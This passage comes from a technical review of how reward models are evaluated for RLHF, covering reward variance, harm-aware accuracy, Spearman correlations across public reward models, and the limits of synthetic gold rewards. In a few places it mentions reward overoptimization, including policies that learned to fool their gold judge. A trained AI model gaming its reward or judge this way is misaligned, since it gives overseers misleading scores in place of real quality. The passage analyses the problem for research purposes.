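Reward variance depends on which responses the policy writes. Suppose a question has two excellent but very different answers, A and B. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and a second gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes A 10% of the time and B once in a million attempts, its reward variance is 0.36 with the first model. With the second, it is 0.000004, and training hardly changes the policy. For a policy with these two probabilities swapped, the second model would be the better choice.

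Razin and colleagues looked for this effect with four public reward models and six initial policies. The table gives the average increase in gold reward over three runs, and SFT marks policies that they had first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback:

| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
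| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, was best for four of the six policies. Choosing it for the other two would have given a selection regret of 16% for Pythia-1B and 13% for Llama-3.2-1B SFT. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most in nearly every case, but little of that increase carried over to the gold reward because its accuracy was low.

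Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses doesn't depend on the policy, so it was highest for RM-Tulu-V2-8B every time, but that was the best reward model for only one policy. Accuracy on the policy's own responses was highest for the best reward model with three policies and tied for highest with a fourth. This supports testing independently trained reward models on the policy's responses, although four reward models are too few to be conclusive. Some of the differences may also be specific to RLOO. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best with RLOO but last with GRPO, although all four results were close.

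### When a mistake in the reward helps

Training can also stall after a fast start. Shang, Strauss and colleagues give an example in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* with five possible responses. The best one has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The initial policy writes the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so its average gold reward is 0.

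In a policy with one adjustable number per response, policy gradient raises that number at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. Training on the gold reward gives these initial rates:

- Best response: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- Mediocre response: 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Each bad response: 0.15 × (−1) = −0.15

The mediocre response gains eight times as fast as the best one because the policy produces it more often. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the best response becomes less likely. After about 450 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the policy produces the mediocre response about 98% of the time and the best one about 0.5% of the time. Training has almost stopped by then, because the mediocre response is hardly better than the policy's average reward of about 0.78 and the best response is too rare to have much influence.

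If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy's average proxy reward starts at −0.9, so only the best response is above average. The best response rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre response falls at a rate of 0.05. After the same 450 updates, the policy produces the best response about 99% of the time and earns an average gold reward of about 0.98. The normalised drop ratio is 0.98/0.78, or about 1.26, even though the proxy has a pairwise error of 0.225.

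The same mistake greatly lowers the gold reward in best-of-n. If none of the responses is the best one, the proxy can't distinguish the mediocre response from the bad ones. With n = 4, the average gold reward is 0.14 when the proxy is used to select the response and 0.76 when the gold reward is used, a ratio of 0.19.

Reward variance at the start of training is 0.82 with the gold reward and 0.19 with the proxy, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would mean choosing the wrong one. The variance with the gold reward falls only later, to about 0.04 after 450 updates, as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

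### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on training.

An error is harmful if the proxy scores a bad response above the best one, because the policy may learn to write the bad response. This probably happened to the policy in *R-Align* that got worse while its reward kept rising. A smaller overestimate can also do harm, because the policy can stall on a common bad response that gets a mediocre score, as it did on the mediocre response in the example.

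An error is usually benign if the proxy scores the response below the policy's average, since training makes such responses less likely. The exception is a response with the highest gold reward, which the policy should learn to write. Errors on responses that the initial policy almost never writes are benign too, but the theorem behind this claim requires the initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. Doubling the training time can lower this threshold by a factor of thousands, so rare responses can still cause overoptimization in a long training run.

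An error is beneficial if it lowers the score of a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best response is rare enough. If the best response has initial probability q, training takes time at least proportional to q^(−14/13) on the gold reward and at most proportional to q^(−1) on the proxy. The ratio of these bounds grows by a factor of only 1.2 each time q falls by a factor of ten, but the actual difference may be larger than the proof guarantees.

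The theory considers one prompt at a time and assumes exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. It also assumes that each response has fixed features, whereas a language model's internal representations change during training. The theorem on beneficial errors also requires the bad responses to have a small total probability, at most 8% if the mediocre reward is 0.8. The five-response example doesn't meet this condition, but the policy stalls anyway.

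The most important assumption may be that learning one response doesn't affect the others. In a language model, learning to write a nearly complete proof probably also makes a complete proof more likely. Shang and colleagues show that when the mediocre and best responses have similar features, the mediocre one doesn't necessarily slow training, and the policy may even need its partial reward to reach the best one. When the features point in opposite directions, the stall gets worse. A developer therefore needs to know how the policy generalizes to tell whether lowering a mediocre response's reward will help.

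Stalling does occur in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to start each response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When following each instruction earned half the reward, the policy learned only the easier one. When it earned a reward only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With two instructions of similar initial difficulty, both kinds of reward tended to work well.

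### Harm-aware accuracy

If some errors do no harm, a test should ignore them. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

r(worse response) < max{r(better response), V̄},

where r is the proxy's score and V̄ is its average score for ten responses from the initial policy to the same prompt. Here is an example with V̄ = 2:

| Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
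|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.0 | correct | correct |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | wrong | correct |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | wrong | wrong |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | wrong | wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 25% and harm-aware accuracy is 50%. The second pair is ranked incorrectly, but both scores are below the policy's average, so training would make both responses less likely.

The measure takes less compute than training, but it can overstate a proxy's accuracy. If the better response in the second pair is the best possible answer, its low score makes the policy less likely to write it, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count this as an error. A proxy that scores every test response below the policy's average would get 100% even if it ranked all of them backwards.

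A weighted version counts a pair of responses more when the policy is more likely to generate them. Each pair's weight is the product of the two responses' probabilities, adjusted for length so that long responses don't count for too little.

### Thirteen reward models and four language models

Shang and colleagues tested these measures with four language models and 13 public reward models, whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. They trained with RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts, with UltraFeedback's responses relabeled by ArmoRM, and measured the gain in gold reward on the same prompts. These are the Spearman correlations between the two, calculated from their published results:

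| Language model | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Weighted harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly did better for the two Llama models, but its best correlation was just under 0.4. Using it made almost no difference for Qwen, where 10 of the 13 reward models had the same score on both measures. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction training, so its responses probably averaged such a low score that few misranked test responses scored below it. Weighting raised some correlations and lowered others.

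With 13 reward models, unrelated rankings typically give correlations between about −0.29 and 0.29. None of the values for ordinary accuracy is far outside that range, and the improvement from harm-aware accuracy could be partly due to chance. However, Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another dataset, another gold reward and a GPT judge.

The next table gives the selection regret from picking the reward model with the highest test score. The last column gives the regret from picking the one with the median gain.

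| Language model | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Median reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 0% | 28.3% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.7% | 0% | 23.9% | 14.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16.0% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 2.5% |

The most accurate reward model was no better than the median one for three of the four language models, and its advantage for the fourth, the larger Llama model, was negligible. The same reward model had the highest harm-aware accuracy for both Llama models and OLMo. It was the best one for both Llama models but came eleventh out of 13 for OLMo.

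Accuracy also did not predict the worst outcomes. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked sixth in accuracy, at 82.8%. It gave OLMo a larger gain (0.281) than any other reward model did, but it lowered the gold reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945 and that of Qwen by 0.969. Every other reward model improved all four policies. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it does not reflect the size of these losses.

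### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

Shang and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, again with labels from ArmoRM. The Spearman correlations between this accuracy and the gain in gold reward were −0.24 and −0.40 for the larger and smaller Llama models, −0.89 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen. For OLMo, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy produced the smallest gain of the 13, and the two with the lowest accuracy produced the largest gains.

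The gold reward supplied RewardBench 2's labels, so disagreement between the two can't be the cause. Shang and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts. This is plausible, but the benchmark's responses also differ from UltraFeedback's, and so does its format, which usually has three worse responses for each better one. Testing the benchmark's prompts with new response pairs would separate the effect of the prompts from the effects of the responses and format.

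A mismatch alone should also push the correlation toward zero, not to −0.89, which is too strong to be chance with 13 reward models. Something about the reward models that did well on RewardBench 2 seems to have made them worse for training OLMo, at least as measured by ArmoRM.

*Personalized RewardBench*, which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, also predicted results only weakly, with Spearman correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. The two older tests it was compared with had correlations of at most 0.09 and 0.14.

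### Why accuracy worked better with corrupted labels

These correlations are far below the 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO that Wen and colleagues found with label-flipped reward models. Both teams measured accuracy on the prompts they used for optimization, so a mismatch in prompts doesn't explain the gap.

A narrower range of accuracies probably explains part of the gap. On the training prompts, the 13 reward models' accuracies ranged only from 77.8% to 86.4%, and each accuracy, measured on 500 test pairs, has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Sampling error could make up nearly half the variance between them, which would lower a correlation of 0.75 to about 0.56. That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. On RewardBench 2, the same models' accuracies ranged more widely, from 38.7% to 73.9%, but predicted the gains even less well.

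A more important limit is that ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of pairs ranks the reward models in the same order for every policy, but the order of their gains depended on the policy. The gains for the two Llama models had a Spearman correlation of 0.78, while those for OLMo and Qwen had a correlation of −0.23, so no single ranking could have predicted both OLMo's and Qwen's results well. This problem couldn't arise in Wen and colleagues' main experiment, which had only one initial policy.

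Their reward models also started from the same language model as the policy and differed mainly in random label errors. Public reward models have different base models and training data, so they are more likely to make systematic mistakes that suit one policy and mislead another. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with a different starting point from the policy could do worse in PPO. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a strong correlation between benchmark scores and policy scores among good reward models. Four of their reward models that shared the policy's starting point scored from 60.0 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, while the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

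Label flipping may also have made accuracy a better predictor of the result, because flipped labels lower both accuracy and reward variance, and low variance may have slowed training. Shang and colleagues rescaled the rewards in every training batch, and in independently trained models, accuracy and score gaps need not go together.

Running best-of-n with the same 13 reward models would help distinguish between these explanations, because best-of-n isn't affected by the size of the score gaps and can't stall on a mediocre response. If accuracy predicted its results well, the problem would mainly be how policy-gradient training uses the scores. If not, systematic errors in the reward models would be more likely.

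## Whether a synthetic gold reward can stand in for human judgement

An experiment with a synthetic gold reward can show that accuracy does not reliably predict regret, even if people would disagree with the gold model's scores. But the choice of gold model can affect how well accuracy predicts regret and which reward model performs best. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward for one language model was −0.11 with ArmoRM as the gold reward and 0.76 with another gold model.

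### A gold reward is also a reward model

Gold models learn from preference data, so they can have the same faults as the proxies. Frick and colleagues tested ArmoRM, the gold reward in both of the main policy-gradient studies, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same language model. It scored the correct answer higher in 71% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of code pairs, and it averaged 61% over five benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM may do better on the more general requests in those two studies, but a policy could earn more ArmoRM reward without writing correct code more often.

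The gold model's faults are hardest to detect when the proxies share them. This is likely if they started from the same language model, as in Wen and colleagues' main experiment, or if the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Suppose a response's gold reward is its true value to people plus a bias, such as extra credit for length. Proxy A has the same bias and proxy B doesn't, and each adds some random noise of its own. If the true value has a variance of 1, and the bias and each proxy's noise have variances of 0.5, the formulas for normally distributed errors give these results for best-of-n:

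| Proxy | Accuracy against the gold reward | NDR under the gold reward | Accuracy against people | NDR with people as judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shares the bias) | 83% | 0.87 | 75% | 0.71 |
| B (no bias) | 73% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.82 |

The experiment would favour A, although people would get better responses with B.

Optimization can make this worse by moving the policy toward responses unlike any in the gold model's training data. If the gold model overrates some of them and the proxy has learned to do the same, gold reward keeps rising while the responses get worse for people, and the experiment misses the overoptimization. Something like this happened in Liu and colleagues' study, where policies with rising gold scores had learned to fool the gold judge.

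### How far a fixed target is enough

The usual reply is that regret can be measured against any fixed, known target. In the example, the more accurate proxy has the higher NDR whether the gold model or people are the judges. The experiment would lead to the wrong choice of proxy, but its result about how accuracy relates to regret would be right. Wen and colleagues found that proxies with similar accuracy had different NDRs when both were measured against the same gold model. Accuracy therefore did not determine regret in their experiment, whether or not people would agree with that gold model. Developers who measure accuracy against human labels have no obvious reason to expect a closer relationship.

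This reply is convincing but limited, because theory had already shown with invented rewards that accuracy can fail. The experiments are useful because they show how often and how badly it fails with realistic errors, and what counts as realistic depends on how reward models differ from people. Positive results depend even more on the errors being realistic. Applying Wen and colleagues' correlation of 0.753 to human preference assumes that a reward model differs from people in much the same way it differs from another model with the same base and training texts.

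### Changing the gold model

Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward. They relabeled the test pairs with the new gold model, and ArmoRM took its place among the 13 proxies. These are the Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward, calculated from their published results:

| Gold reward | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
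|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Skywork | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores some errors that training would make harmless, was the better predictor both times, but ordinary accuracy went from useless to quite informative when the gold reward changed. Changing the training dataset while keeping ArmoRM as the gold reward had no such effect, and the correlation was −0.27.

Much of the difference is probably due to five of the 13 proxies belonging to the same Skywork series as the new gold model. Under that gold model, these five produced the largest gains and were among the six most accurate proxies. With ArmoRM as the gold reward, they had ranked fifth to ninth in gain. The correlation between accuracy and gain was 0.05 among these five. It was 0.50 among the other eight, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Accuracy may therefore have predicted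 gain mainly by separating the Skywork proxies from the rest.

The best proxies also differed between the two gold models. For the 12 proxies in both experiments, the two sets of gains had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10. Some of this difference is noise, because the gains varied much more between runs with the Skywork gold model. Neither gold model is obviously closer to human judgement. The Skywork model came first in Malik and colleagues' published RewardBench 2 ranking, with a score of 84.1, but last in Luo and colleagues' test on pairs that reward models rank differently.

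### A GPT model as the judge

Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare the trained policies with the initial ones, using one response from each on 500 prompts. Accuracy was still measured against ArmoRM's labels. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from their results:

| Language model | Accuracy and ArmoRM gain | Accuracy and GPT win rate | ArmoRM gain and GPT win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
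| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Accuracy predicted the GPT win rates about as poorly as it predicted the ArmoRM gains, so the weak correlations don't come only from using ArmoRM to grade the policies. Harm-aware accuracy kept a clear advantage only for the smaller Llama model, where its correlation with the win rate was 0.55.

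ArmoRM and the GPT judge ranked the policies similarly for two of the language models and less similarly for the other two. Closer agreement would be hard to get from these data, because all but one of the policies trained from the smaller Llama model won between 69.5% and 75.5% of comparisons, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Shang and colleagues also judged only one training run per reward model.

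The exception was the policy trained on internlm2-1_8b-reward, the only one to lose gold reward under ArmoRM. It lost almost as much under the Skywork model (1.768 points) and won only 0.9% of the GPT judge's comparisons. A synthetic gold reward therefore seems much more reliable for detecting a reward model that produces a very bad policy than for ranking several good reward models.

### Checking a gold judge of stories

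Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, and their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83% of the same pairs. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the reasoning judge would agree with the votes on about 69% of pairs, but the true figure could be anywhere from 62% to 96%. Scoring the proxies against the votes as well would take little extra work and would show whether the reasoning judges are also more accurate at predicting human readers' preferences.

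The 79% also applies only to stories that people wrote. When the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a direct judge of the same size reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it cannot penalize repetition across prompts. Readers would probably notice the repetition after a few stories. Human judges who each saw only one pair could miss it too, so replacing the gold judge with people wouldn't fix this unless the test also changed.

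Raychev and colleagues then used a second, larger judge to compare stories from policies trained with direct judges and policies trained with reasoning judges. The comparison covered 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes, with the stories in random order. The gold judge had rated the direct judges' policies higher at both sizes, but the second judge chose their stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). It chose them in 17 of 40 comparisons for the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 for the 14-billion-parameter judges.

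This result doesn't settle which kind of judge trains better policies, but it suggests that any advantage is smaller than the gold ratings imply. By those ratings, the direct judges' policies should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons, well above the upper end of the interval. The second judge used different criteria and gave only one verdict per pair, which could account for part of the gap. Like the gold judge, it was a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so this comparison can't rule out a bias that the two share.

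Raychev and colleagues suggest one such bias. On unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the language models they started from. The gold judge and the direct proxies might then agree because of their common origin rather than because the stories are good. One could test this by having the gold judge and its untuned version compare the same pairs of early and late policy stories, then checking whether they agree more often on the late ones.

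A check with human raters need not be very expensive, since about 400 comparisons between two finished policies would reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points. The gold model would still do all the scoring during optimization, where human judgement is impractical.

### Studies that grade policies in other ways

Wen and colleagues ran a check without labels from a gold model. They measured the accuracy of various public reward models on RewardBench, using its own labels, and used each one for best-of-32 sampling from a Llama-3 model on the questions in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. GPT-4o then graded the selected responses. Responses selected by more accurate reward models tended to score higher, but reward models of similar accuracy led to different scores, as in the main experiment. Some of these differences may be noise because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the grades still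 came from a model rather than from people.

Frick and colleagues come closest to measuring human judgement because people judged their finished policies, but they could test only nine reward models. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in the human votes. This finding agrees with the negative correlations that Shang and colleagues found for RewardBench 2, and it is the best evidence that such failures are not just an artefact of ArmoRM. Wen and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in their main experiment, but their reward models varied much more in quality, and they tested them on the same prompts they used for optimization.

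Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results on downstream tasks and found a strong correlation for best-of-n. For PPO, they describe the benchmark as helpful but not sufficient if the reward model and the policy have different lineages. This difference between best-of-n and PPO agrees with the synthetic experiments. However, Malik and colleagues' results conflict with the strongly negative correlation that Shang and colleagues found for OLMo, though that study relabeled the benchmark with ArmoRM.

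Kim and colleagues judged reward model tests by how well they predicted overoptimization, using answer correctness as one of their gold standards. By that standard, a test with well-chosen wrong solutions reached an r² of 0.82, while other choices did much worse. The choice of test responses therefore matters even without a learned gold reward. This supports the synthetic results only indirectly, because overoptimization is not the same as regret.

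### Gold rewards that can be computed exactly

For some tasks, a program can supply the gold reward. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from benchmarks with automatic checks, such as unit tests for code. They dropped prompts for which all answers were right or all were wrong. Best-of-32 with the gold reward is therefore always correct, and regret is easy to calculate. If 40% of the answers are correct and a reward model picks a correct one for 55% of the prompts, its NDR is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25.

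Many reward models showed overoptimization on the code benchmark in this experiment, so overoptimization can't just be caused by using learned gold rewards. But Frick and colleagues removed most prompts with fewer than 10% correct answers, where finding a good response is hardest. Correctness is also only part of what people want from a response, and the checks for it can be wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that unit tests are incomplete and that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps.

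A simulator can supply an exact target for tasks without a right answer. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) studied the design of genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell perform a logical operation. Flynn used a simulator that needs little compute to choose a design, and a more detailed one as the reference. There were only 21,362 designs, so Flynn could score them all, find the best and the worst, and calculate regret as a share of the full range, which nobody can do for a language model. Regret averaged 0.369 over 72 combinations of gene library, circuit and reference, and was zero in only six.

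Even when regret is calculated exactly, it depends on the choice of reference. For one yeast library, the average regret was 0.113 when the reference measured signal quality in single cells and 0.801 when it measured the burden on cell growth. In another test, Flynn scored the same selected designs against two references. As the search for a high score on the low-compute simulator intensified, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 under the growth reference but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 under one that measured how clearly the circuit's on and off states differ. Both references combine laboratory measurements of individual gates, and nobody has checked their predictions against complete circuits in living cells.
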